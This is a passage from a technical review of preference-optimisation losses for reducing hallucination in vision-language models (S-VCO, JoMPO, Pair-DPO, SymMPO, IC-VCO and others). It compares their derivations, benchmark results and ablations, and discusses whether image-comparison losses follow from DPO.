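Wu and colleagues' loss, S-VCO (Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization), divides each comparison in two by adding a case with no image, written $\varnothing$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m, y) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m, y) - \hat r(\varnothing, y)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m', y) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing, y) - \hat r(m', y)\big)$$

The attend term falls when the matching image $m$ makes the answer more likely than no image does. The reject term falls when the contradicting image $m'$ makes it less likely than no image does. The full loss adds up both terms for both answers:

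$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m_{\text{dog}}, y_{\text{dog}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m_{\text{cat}}, y_{\text{dog}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m_{\text{cat}}, y_{\text{cat}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m_{\text{dog}}, y_{\text{cat}})$$

At the start of training, the attend term pushes the answer's probability in the no-image case down exactly as hard as the reject term pushes it up. These pushes cancel, so the first step is the same as for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}$. The no-image case starts to matter when its gap to one image outgrows its gap to the other. If the log-ratios under the two images differ by 10 and the no-image case lies halfway between them, the two terms add up to 0.948. If the no-image case is level with the contradicting image, they add up to 1.006. The loss therefore mildly favors equal gaps, but Wu and colleagues did not train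 a version without this pressure. S-VCO also has no anchor, so the loss stays the same if an answer's probability falls by the same factor in all three cases.

They trained two models for two epochs on 10,909 pairs from MVC, their filtered collection of contrasting images. Besides MMHal-Bench, they tested them on benchmarks of visual perception (CV-Bench, MMVP and RealWorldQA), general ability (MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench), reading text in images (TextVQA) and science knowledge (ScienceQA). Higher scores are better, except for the hallucination rate.

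| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B: untrained | S-VCO | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B: untrained | S-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | 2.16 | 2.75 | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | 57 | 46 | 46 | 35 |
| CV-Bench | 59.3 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| MMVP | 56.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 35.3 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 61.2 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 85.0 |
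| TextVQA | 46.4 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Average relative improvement | | 12.17% | | 8.59% |

The gains are broad, but the average gives a lot of weight to one small benchmark. MMHal-Bench supplies two of the nine measures, and for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B these account for slightly more than half of the 8.59 percent average gain. The hallucination rate fell by 11 points in both models, which is about one and a half standard errors on 96 questions. Wu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 31 steps, about 22 per run, and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. They treated the competing methods similarly, so this selection probably inflates all the gains. None of the benchmarks counts invented objects in free descriptions.

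The ablations use LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B:

| Training | Average relative improvement | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-VCO | 8.59% | 3.28 | 35 |
| without symmetry | 5.98% | 3.16 | 39 |
| on unfiltered data | 6.83% | 3.10 | 35 |
| supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs | −1.96% | 2.68 | 46 |

The model did better with the symmetric loss on eight of the nine measures, although most of the differences are small. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer shortcuts, but removing the symmetry removes half of the comparisons and all training on the second answer, which could also explain the difference. A one-sided run on twice as many pairs would help separate these explanations. The one-sided version still gained 5.98 percent, so it can't have learned only to detect synthetic images.

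Deng and colleagues compared six methods and found that S-VCO scored slightly below MDPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and slightly above it on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Wu and colleagues had found S-VCO well ahead of MDPO on the first of these models, so its advantage seems to depend on the data and the benchmarks.

### JoMPO

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, pair existing images instead of altering them. They searched about 17 million images from five collections, including COCO and ImageNet, for pairs with nearly the same CLIP embeddings (similarity above 0.95) but different DINOv2 embeddings (below 0.6). One pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing right in one image and left in the other. GPT-4o wrote one prompt for each pair and an answer for each image. Their dataset, VTC, has 5,025 pairs, of which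 1,745 differ mainly in colour or appearance and 1,424 in whether some feature is present.

The JoMPO loss has four terms. Two are ordinary response comparisons, one under each image. The other two each rank one answer under three conditions, with the matching image first, no image second and the contradicting image last, using the same list formula as LPOI. At the start of training, each ranking term pushes its answer up by $0.67\beta$ under the matching image, up by $0.17\beta$ with no image, and down by $0.83\beta$ under the contradicting image. The upward push with no image is a little odd for a method meant to weaken the language prior.

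Kim and Yoon fine-tuned the models on correct answers before applying JoMPO. They compared it with DPO and with DPO plus an image comparison based on crops, also trained on VTC:

| Model | Training | Object HalBench, responses (%) | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 61 |
| | DPO | 28.3 | 26.8 | 59.0 | 52 |
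| | DPO and crops | 26.0 | 23.0 | 57.6 | 50 |
| | JoMPO | 12.3 | 20.8 | 58.9 | 43 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 51.0 | 31.8 | 51.9 | 52 |
| | DPO | 36.0 | 27.8 | 58.4 | 47 |
| | DPO and crops | 30.3 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 48 |
| | JoMPO | 13.0 | 24.1 | 61.7 | 39 |

On Object HalBench, JoMPO's advantage over the version with crops is more than four standard errors for both models, assuming 300 responses. Its Cover on AMBER is also higher, so the models did not lower their hallucination rates there by naming fewer real objects. The result on Qwen2-VL-7B is less favourable, because Cover fell from 72.1 to 62.0 percent as AMBER Hal fell from 54.5 to 23.5 percent.

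Symmetry explains little of the AMBER result. Removing it raised the 7B model's Hal only from 20.8 to 21.3 percent, while removing the ranking raised it to 24.0. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate rose from 43 to 49 percent without symmetry and to 47 without the ranking, differences of four to six questions. Kim and Yoon don't report this ablation for Object HalBench, where JoMPO gained most.

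In another of their experiments, which bears on the shortcut argument, they kept the one-sided image comparison and changed only the altered image. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 50.0 percent with VTC's contrasting images, 50.0 percent with crops and 53.3 percent with random images. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 81.7 percent with contrasting images and 81.4 percent with crops. If crops taught the model little beyond recognising crops, the contrasting images, which are real and contradict the answer, should have done clearly better. The results show no sign of a large difference, though the test is too small to rule out a moderate one.

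### Pair-DPO

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the symmetric loss to pathology slides, which are tissue scans of up to billions of pixels. Editing a tumour convincingly into such a scan is impractical, but hospitals already have suitable pairs of slides because pathology reports record the same findings as present in some patients and absent in others. For example, the paper pairs two breast cancer slides whose reports give opposite answers to the question "Is necrosis present in the invasive ductal carcinoma?"

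Their loss, Pair-DPO, is half of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}$, with the two slides in place of the dog and cat pictures and without the no-image midpoint. The slides come from different patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same institution. Institutions stain and scan tissue differently, so a model could otherwise learn to recognise the stain. Pairing doesn't remove every other difference between two patients, so a model could still learn some feature that often accompanies necrosis. The reports also describe the whole specimen, while a slide shows only one section of it, so the recorded finding may not be visible on the slide.

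Zhang and colleagues compared Pair-DPO with a version of MDPO that alters the image by removing the slide tiles that show disease. All runs lasted 2,000 steps and started from the same fine-tuned model, which combines a frozen pathology encoder with Qwen2.5-7B. In the mixed runs, about a quarter of the steps used pairs and the rest were ordinary fine-tuning.

The test used new pairs of real slides with opposite findings. Sensitivity is the total absolute difference between the model's answer probabilities for the two slides, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Directional accuracy is how often a change of answer goes the right way, with 50 percent expected by chance. Evidence-weighted accuracy, measured on a separate set of questions, is the accuracy with the slide multiplied by the proportion by which the slide reduces errors compared with a blank image.

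| Training | Evidence-weighted accuracy (%) | Directional accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 12.70 | 59.1 | 0.072 |
| fine-tuning only | 12.55 | 60.5 | 0.084 |
| fine-tuning and MDPO pairs | 13.94 | 60.7 | 0.090 |
| fine-tuning and Pair-DPO | 15.29 | 65.5 | 0.108 |
| MDPO pairs only | 13.88 | 57.7 | 0.067 |
| Pair-DPO only | 16.69 | 64.8 | 0.190 |

Training only on MDPO pairs left sensitivity at 0.067, no higher than at the start, while Pair-DPO raised it to 0.190. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise the missing tiles instead of the disease. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the shortcut, because it shows that what the model learned from damaged slides did not carry over to undamaged ones.

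This comparison is still indirect because Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the MDPO model separated intact slides from slides with missing tiles. The model may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned little. The sensitivity test also favours Pair-DPO because it uses the same kind of pair as Pair-DPO's training. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap for both directional accuracy and evidence-weighted accuracy.

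The mixed run with Pair-DPO produced the final model, PairSlide. It answered 67.4 percent of the questions correctly with the slide and 57.8 percent with a blank image, a difference of 9.6 points, so its evidence-weighted accuracy of 15.29 percent may overstate how much the slides contributed. On two external collections, PairSlide scored 57.6 and 59.0 percent, 9.7 and 3.4 points above the best competing model. The competing models had different training data, so these margins are weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

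### Fine-tuning on both true answers

Each pair in a symmetric dataset contains two correct examples, and training on these might help a model even without any comparison. When Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on both halves of MVC, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B became slightly worse on average. Zhang and colleagues got a different result with ordinary photographs. They used NaturalBench, in which one question goes with two photographs that have different correct answers, and trained eight models on 1,886 pairs. Group accuracy is the share of sets, each with two photographs and two questions, for which the model gets all four answers right.

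| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: group accuracy (%) | Sensitivity | Qwen3-VL-8B: group accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4 | 0.430 | 30.3 | 1.129 |
| fine-tuning only | 18.4 | 0.728 | 38.9 | 1.184 |
| with S-VCO-style loss | 19.5 | 0.742 | 41.0 | 1.239 |
| with Pair-DPO | 21.0 | 0.908 | 39.8 | 1.277 |

Across the eight models, fine-tuning alone raised group accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Pair-DPO had the highest sensitivity on every model, though it tied for highest on one. The comparison therefore makes answers depend more on the image, but most of the gain in accuracy comes from learning the right answers. Fine-tuning may have helped so much because the training and test questions have the same format here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

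Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, extend the symmetric idea to more than two images. They collect the wrong answers that a model is inclined to give about a photograph, then edit the photograph to make each one true. If a model miscounts three elephants as four, the editor adds an elephant. Their loss, RealmMatch, has a contrast over images (which image fits this answer?), a contrast over responses (which answer fits this image?) and ordinary fine-tuning on the matching pairs. It doesn't use a reference model. These are results for Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model than LLaVA-1.5:

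| Training | Object HalBench, responses (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | HallusionBench aAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.3 | 47.9 | 71.6 |
| fine-tuning, original images only | 11.0 | 35.4 | 62.2 |
| fine-tuning, original and edited images | 12.3 | 35.4 | 74.7 |
| RealmMatch without the image contrast | 10.7 | 32.3 | 76.6 |
| RealmMatch | 8.7 | 27.1 | 80.0 |

Most of the fall on Object HalBench came from fine-tuning on the original images alone. The model may have learned to give more cautious or shorter answers. The edited images made more difference on HallusionBench, where fine-tuning without them reduced accuracy by more than nine points. Adding the image contrast to the rest of RealmMatch improved all three scores, but by only six responses on Object HalBench and five questions on MMHal-Bench.

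### The cost of a second true answer

A one-sided loss can use any photograph with a good answer, because a program can quickly crop the picture to make the altered image. The symmetric loss also needs a second answer that is true of the second image, and each answer must be false for the other image. Editing mistakes do more harm with the symmetric loss. If the editor fails to replace a dog with a cat, the symmetric loss trains the model to say "cat" when the image shows a dog, whereas the one-sided loss only makes a true answer less likely.

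Cui and colleagues tried to turn 142,647 wrong answers into images, and 43,483 of them, or 30 percent, led to pairs that passed all the checks. Each generated image cost 0.35 yuan, so the images cost at least 1.15 yuan per usable pair, not counting automated checks and human review. Twelve annotators checked that each image supported its own answer and no other answer in its group.

Synthetic edits can also leave marks that a model could use together with the text. About 73 percent of MVC's pairs contain a synthetic image, which always comes with the changed caption. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their local edits may contain artefacts too. Pairs of existing photographs avoid this problem, but they have more differences that are unrelated to the answer. Such pairs are also scarce. Kim and Yoon searched 17 million images and found about 5,000 pairs, though they compared images only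 within batches of 2,048.

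## The objection that the loss does not follow from DPO

The partition function cancels in ordinary DPO because both responses share an image, but not in the image-comparison loss, whose two terms contain different images. Liu and colleagues made this a central objection to MDPO and similar methods in their SymMPO paper (NeurIPS 2025), and Deng and colleagues repeated it in 2026. Both groups designed losses that avoid the problem.

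### The leftover term

In the DPO derivation, a reward is the best model's implicit reward, written here as $\hat r(m, y)$, plus $\beta \log Z(m, x)$. To compare one answer under an original image $m$ and an altered image $m'$, Bradley-Terry needs the difference between two such rewards:

$$r(m, x, y) - r(m', x, y) = \hat r(m, y) - \hat r(m', y) + \beta \log \frac{Z(m, x)}{Z(m', x)}$$

The image-comparison loss contains the two implicit rewards and omits the last term.

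An example with only two possible answers shows how large the omission is. Answer A is true of the original image and answer B is true of the altered one. A true answer earns a reward of 1, a false one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model gives both answers equal probability for the original image, but for the altered image it gives most of the probability to A, the false answer.

| | Original: A | Original: B | Altered: A | Altered: B |
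|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best model's probability | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| Implicit reward | 0.380 | −0.620 | −0.159 | 0.841 |

The partition functions are

$$Z(m, x) = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.859, \qquad Z(m', x) = 0.9 + 0.1e \approx 1.172$$

The true reward for A is 1 point higher under the original image. The best model's implicit rewards differ by only $0.380 + 0.159 \approx 0.538$, and the leftover term, $\log(1.859/1.172) \approx 0.462$, makes up the rest. A judge who followed Bradley-Terry with the true rewards would match A with the original image 73 percent of the time, but the implicit rewards predict 63 percent. Fitting the judge's choices without the leftover term would therefore push the difference in implicit rewards above the best model's 0.538.

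The leftover term can reverse the order. Suppose the fixed answer, A, is vague but true and has a reward of 1, while B is a detailed answer with a reward of 3. The altured image is black, so both answers earn 0 there. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 under both images, the best model lowers the log-probability of A by 1.43 under the original image and leaves it unchanged under the black one. The image-comparison loss does the opposite, training the model to raise the log-probability of A, relative to the reference model, more under the original image than under the black one. The reversal requires a fixed answer much worse than another the model could have written, which is less likely when the preferred responses are chosen carefully.

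In real training no judge compares the images. A program makes the altered image, and the original wins every time. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, with or without the leftover term, so no finite gap is the target. What changes is how hard each pair pushes. Liu and colleagues show this by writing $u$ for the difference in implicit rewards and $c$ for the leftover term, which they treat as a constant:

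$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sigma(-(u + c))\,\nabla_\theta u, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

For a single pair, both gradients point in the same direction. At the start of training $u$ is zero, and in the two-answer case the factor in front is 0.387 with the leftover term and 0.5 without it, so the full loss would give a gradient 23 percent smaller. Over a whole dataset the gradients also differ in direction, because each pair has its own $c$ and therefore its own weight. Liu and colleagues expect equal weighting to make a model attend too much to uninformative images and reason too little about complex ones. This is an interpretation of the formula, and their experiments don't measure it.

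### Is there a reward scale shared by all images?

The best reply to the objection comes from the original DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the input. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta \log Z$ from any reward in the class gives this normalised reward. Its partition function is 1 for every input, so the leftover term is $\beta \log 1 = 0$.

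In the two-answer case, normalising subtracts 0.620 from both rewards under the original image and 0.159 from both under the altered one, which gives the implicit rewards in the last row of the table. The true answer's reward is still 1 point higher than the false one's under each image. The reward for A now differs by 0.538 between the two images, which is the quantity in the loss.

The reply works only if one may choose the normalised reward freely. This choice is harmless in ordinary DPO, but the offset it removes can affect a comparison across images. The original and normalised rewards are equivalent by Rafailov and colleagues' definition, yet they give probabilities of 73 and 63 percent for the same choice between images. Using the normalised reward here is therefore an assumption about what the comparison means.

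On a fairly natural reading of the assumption, the normalised reward compares the quality of an answer with that of what the reference model would otherwise write, because the partition function is large when the reference model already tends to give good answers about an image. The true answer B has a normalised reward of 0.841 under the altered image, where the reference model is usually wrong, while the true answer A has only 0.380 under the original. The normalised reward measures how much training should raise an answer's probability, and it is a poor measure of how true the answer is.

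So the objection needs rewards that are comparable across images, and ordinary preference data doesn't supply them. People or models rank two responses to one photograph, which says nothing about whether the better response to a second photograph is better still. Truth could supply such a scale, as it does in the two-answer case. If true answers earn 1, false ones earn 0, and the reference model answers truly with probability $p$, then

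$$Z = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

With the usual $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is about 22,000. Unless $p$ is tiny, the leftover term is then close to $\beta \log(p/p')$, where $p'$ is the same probability for the altered image. For $p = 0.5$ and $p' = 0.1$, the term is 0.16 instead of 0.46, and the uncorrected push at the start of training is too strong by 8 percent of its own size. The term would make up half of the reward gap only if the reference model were about 150 times as likely to answer truly about one image as about the other. That seems very unlikely for short answers, but it is possible for long descriptions, which are rarely true in every detail.

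Another choice of reward scale removes the term altogether. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) replace each response's reward with its rank, the share of the reference model's responses to the same input that score no higher. If the original rewards vary continuously, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every input. The partition function $Z$ is then always $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, or about 2,200 for $\beta = 0.1$, so it would be the same for two different images. Matrenok and colleagues worked with text and aimed to train on single responses, but their result shows that the leftover term depends on how one measures reward as well as on the change of image.

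They also explain why nobody can simply estimate the term and put it back. The partition function is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

The two papers that raise the objection disagree about what $Z$ is. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't depend on the model in training, and Deng and colleagues call it "policy-dependent". Both write the reward with the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the best model, and that makes the definition of $Z$ circular:

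$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, x)\, e^{r(m,x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid m, x)\, Z(m, x) = Z(m, x)$$

Any positive number satisfies this equation. If some outside standard fixes the rewards, Liu and colleagues are right that $Z$ stays constant during training. If the rewards are only those implied by the trained model, nothing else determines $Z$, so it can be set to 1.

### The loss as a guess about the image

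The loss can also be defended without deriving it from DPO. Wang and colleagues state the image comparison directly, arguing that a preference label should depend on visual information when only the image varies. Li and colleagues do much the same for MISP-DPO. They drop the partition function when introducing DPO for text, then vary the image while holding the answer fixed.

The formula does have an independent justification. Suppose someone flips a coin to pick one of two images and the model writes an answer $y$ about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin picked the original image is

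$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid m', x)} = \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m', x)\big)$$

The image-comparison loss can be read as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The answer's probabilities under the two images can be used to guess which image it matches. No partition function is missing from this guess, because the model's probabilities over answers already sum to one under each image. The loss trains the guess after subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities and multiplying the result by $\beta$.

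DPO's guarantee therefore no longer applies, so a model that minimises the loss does not necessarily strike the best balance between reward and drift. Guessing which image goes with an answer also differs in practice from answering a question. In use, the model receives one image and has to choose between answers. If it gives a true answer a probability of 0.4 under the original image and 0.1 under the altered one, the guess about the image is right 80 percent of the time, but when shown the original image the model may still give a false answer the remaining 60 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues raise this as a second objection, which they call "indirect preference supervision". It doesn't depend on the partition function, and it seems the more serious of the two.

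### SymMPO

Liu and colleagues' repair is to compare responses again, once under each image. Let $y$ be a true answer for image $m$ and $y'$ a true answer for image $m'$, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The pair loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m, y) - \hat r(m, y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m', y') - \hat r(m', y)\big)$$

Each term contains only one image, so its partition function cancels. If the original shows a white cup and the altered image a red one, the model learns to prefer "white" to "red" for the original and the reverse for the altered image. A general preference for one of the answers doesn't reduce the loss, because it lowers one term and raises the other. A general tendency to make answers less likely for odd-looking images doesn't reduce it either, because it affects both answers in a term equally.

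At the start of training, however, this loss has the same gradient as the simple symmetric image comparison. Both losses raise the probability of the answer in the two matching combinations of image and answer and lower it in the two mismatched ones, with equal strength. The gradients differ only later, when the gaps between the combinations differ and the sigmoid weights them differently. For symmetric data, the repair therefore changes how the comparisons are weighted much more than what the model learns from them.

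SymMPO adds a margin-consistency term. Write $\Delta$ for the lead of the right answer over the wrong one under each image, measured in log-ratios to the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big(\Delta(m) - \Delta(m')\big)^2$$

The reasoning is that two nearly identical images should produce equally strong preferences. That is plausible when the only difference is an edited cup. But in the main experiments the second image is a similar photograph from the dataset, and one photograph may well be harder to interpret than the other.

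The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SymMPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The anchor covers both true answers. The margin term is weaker than the others but not negligible. If the leads are 10 and 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, it pushes on each lead roughly a tenth as strongly as the pair loss does.

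Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for two epochs on about 21,400 image-prompt pairs. They sampled several responses from the model and had Qwen2.5-VL-32B write a detailed caption of each image. DeepSeek-V3 then sorted the claims in the responses into those that agreed with the caption and those that contradicted it, and wrote a good and a bad answer from them. These are the results with one term removed at a time:

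| Version | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) | HallusionBench aAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 9.7 | 42.7 | 82.6 | 44.3 |
| without the pair loss | 18.1 | 10.6 | 50.0 | 81.7 | 43.2 |
| without the margin term | 21.1 | 11.0 | 54.2 | 82.0 | 44.5 |
| without the anchor | 21.6 | 11.6 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 40.8 |

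The pair loss is the actual repair, but its benefit is small. Without it, about four fewer responses out of 300 contained hallucinations on Object HalBench, while seven more answers out of 96 did on MMHal-Bench. Removing the lightly weighted margin term worsened the MMHal-Bench result more than removing the pair loss did, which suggests that much of the variation between these runs is noise. Only the anchor's effect on MMHal-Bench, a difference of 16 questions, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

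Liu and colleagues also trained MDPO on the same data. On Object HalBench, SymMPO's response-level hallucination rate was lower than MDPO's by 0.4 points for the 7B model and 0.5 points for the 13B model, but ordinary DPO beat both methods. On MMHal-Bench, SymMPO's hallucination rate was lower than MDPO's by 7.3 points for the 7B model and 4.2 points for the 13B model. SymMPO also trains on a true answer for the second image, which MDPO doesn't use, so these modest gains can't be attributed to the cancelled partition function alone.

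### IC-VCO

Deng and colleagues wanted to keep a direct comparison between images, so they show the model both at once. Their method, IC-VCO (In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization), puts the original and the altered image into one input $M$. It adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "respond based on the first image", to name the target. With $x_1$ for the prompt that names the original, the loss compares two answers:

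$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(M, x_1, y) - \hat r(M, x_1, y')\big)$$

In a mirrored term, the instruction refers to the altered image and $y'$ is the preferred answer. Both answers in a comparison have the same images and instruction, so the partition function $Z(M, x_1)$ cancels. The program randomises the order of the images so that the model can't learn to favour one position.

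People usually ask about one image, so IC-VCO also includes an ordinary response comparison for each image on its own. A distillation term connects the two settings. Let $p_{\text{multi}}$ be the probability of preferring the right answer when the model receives both images, and $p_{\text{single}}$ the same probability with one image. The term trains $p_{\text{single}}$ towards $p_{\text{multi}}$, but only under two conditions:

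- $p_{\text{multi}}$ is above 0.5, so the two-image preference is correct.
- $p_{\text{single}}$ is below $p_{\text{multi}}$, so the single-image preference has something to gain.

If the probabilities are 0.8 with two images and 0.6 with one, the term pushes the single-image probability up towards 0.8. If the single-image probability is already 0.9, the term has no effect. No gradient flows into $p_{\text{multi}}$, so the model can't lower the loss by becoming less sure when it has both images. The distillation depends on the two-image comparison being more accurate than the single-image one, and during training it did order the answers correctly more often. The two-image comparison was 8.4 points more accurate when the target came second than when it came first, while single-image accuracy differed by only 0.6 points.

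IC-VCO had the best average score of the six methods on both models, with both synthetic and edited images. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, which averaged 59.14 before training, it led the best competing method by 1.19 points with synthetic images and 1.24 with edited ones. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which started from 62.46, the leads were only 0.26 and 0.48 points. About two thirds of the lead on the first model comes from BLINK, a test of visual perception in which many questions show several images, which gives an advantage to a method that trains on two images at a time. Deng and colleagues also didn't compare IC-VCO with the full SymMPO. They left out its ordinary response comparison because it requires an extra rejected answer for each image.

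The ablation used LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and the edited images:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| IC-VCO | 63.35 |
| without the conditions on distillation | 63.22 |
| without blocking the gradient into $p_{\text{multi}}$ | 63.12 |
| without distillation | 63.04 |
| without the single-image part | 62.69 |
| without the anchor | 61.15 |

The anchor matters most, as it did for SymMPO. Without it, IC-VCO scored slightly lower than S-VCO on the same data. S-VCO reached 61.41 even though it also has no anchor and compares answers across images.

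The objection also applies to the anchor, which doesn't strictly follow from DPO. The anchor contains the implicit reward of one response, with no second term to cancel the partition function $Z$. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that $Z$ cancels in losses that compare two responses to the same prompt, but that a loss on single responses has to learn it explicitly. SymMPO and IC-VCO both keep the anchor without learning $Z$. If an unknown offset for each image is acceptable in the anchor, it is hard to see why it should disqualify the image comparison.

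### Testing the effect of the mismatch

Deng and colleagues tried to measure directly how much the uncancelled partition functions hurt performance. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on single images with response pairs, where the partition functions cancel, and then with image pairs, where they don't. Switching to image pairs lowered the average score by 1.97 points with synthetic images and by 0.56 points with edited ones.

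The direction and pattern of the results both fit the objection. An edited image is very similar to its original, so the two partition functions should be similar and the leftover term small. But the experiment changes the supervision as well as the leftover term. Response pairs train the model to choose between answers about one image, as the benchmarks require, whereas image pairs train it to guess which image an answer belongs to. Image pairs also reward shortcuts such as recognising a synthetic style, and edited images offer fewer of these. Either difference could cause a large drop in performance with synthetic images and a small one with edited images, even if the leftover term did no harm.

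In a second test, Deng and colleagues gave the model both images every time and compared the same answer under the two instructions that name the target. This again gives the two terms different partition functions. The score fell, but by less than in the first test. Deng and colleagues suggest that changing an instruction disturbs the model's probabilities less than swapping an image. This test has the same confound as the first, since it also replaces a choice between answers with a guess about the input.

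Text-only training offers a cleaner way to cancel the term. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, trained models to follow instructions with several constraints, using pairs of instructions that differ slightly and a correct response to each. They put all four combinations of instruction and response into one sigmoid. With images in place of instructions, the loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(m, y) - \hat r(m', y)\big] + \big[\hat r(m', y') - \hat r(m, y')\big]\Big)$$

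The first bracket omits a leftover term $c$ and the second omits $-c$, so the omitted terms cancel in the sum. A symmetric image comparison can therefore be derived from a Bradley-Terry model of matched against mismatched groups, without putting two images in one prompt. Comparing this loss with the two-sigmoid version on the same image pairs would isolate the effect of the leftover term better than switching from response pairs to image pairs, because both versions use the same four combinations and their gradients initially point in the same direction.

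Zhang and colleagues' ablation compares the two kinds of pair separately. Averaged over eight scores from four instruction-following benchmarks, the results were:

| Comparisons used | Leftover term? | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| responses only | no | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| instructions only | yes | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| both, in one sigmoid | no | 66.7 | 72.0 |

Comparing instructions was slightly worse than comparing responses for one model and slightly better for the other. If the leftover term seriously distorted training, the difference should have been larger and more consistent. However, the term may have been small in this case, because instructions that differ in one constraint may have similar partition functions.

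They also tested a version that takes less compute. It drops half of the expression and keeps $2\hat r(x_1, y_1) - \hat r(x_1, y_2) - \hat r(x_2, y_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two instructions. One copy of $\beta \log Z(x_1)$ then does not cancel, so the leftover term returns. The average score fell by 0.48 points but was still 2.03 points above DPO's. This version also trains on fewer combinations, so the leftover term may account for only part of the drop.

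## Other methods that use an altered image

Several methods use the altered image in other ways, which avoids the uncancelled partition functions. Some show it to the model to get a bad answer, then use that answer as the rejected response in an ordinary response comparison. Others use it to reduce the language prior's influence on each word, or to compute a bonus in reinforcement learning.

### Using the altered image to write the rejected response

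Models often describe a degraded copy of a photograph badly, so a program can collect these descriptions as rejected responses without human help. POVID, an early example from 2024, obtained rejected responses both by inserting hallucinations into good answers and by distorting images (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024, *V-DPO*). Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *HII-DPO*) later compared POVID with MDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 52.7 percent before training, 33.4 percent with POVID and 30.7 percent with MDPO. The two methods learned from different data, so the small difference between them can't be attributed to their losses.

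Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualDeltas*, build the pairs entirely from the model's own answers. The model answers each question twice, once with the original image $m$ and once with a copy shrunk to a tenth of its width and height. The answer to the original is the preferred response $y_{\text{orig}}$, and the answer to the small copy is the rejected response $y_{\text{small}}$. The loss then compares both under the original:

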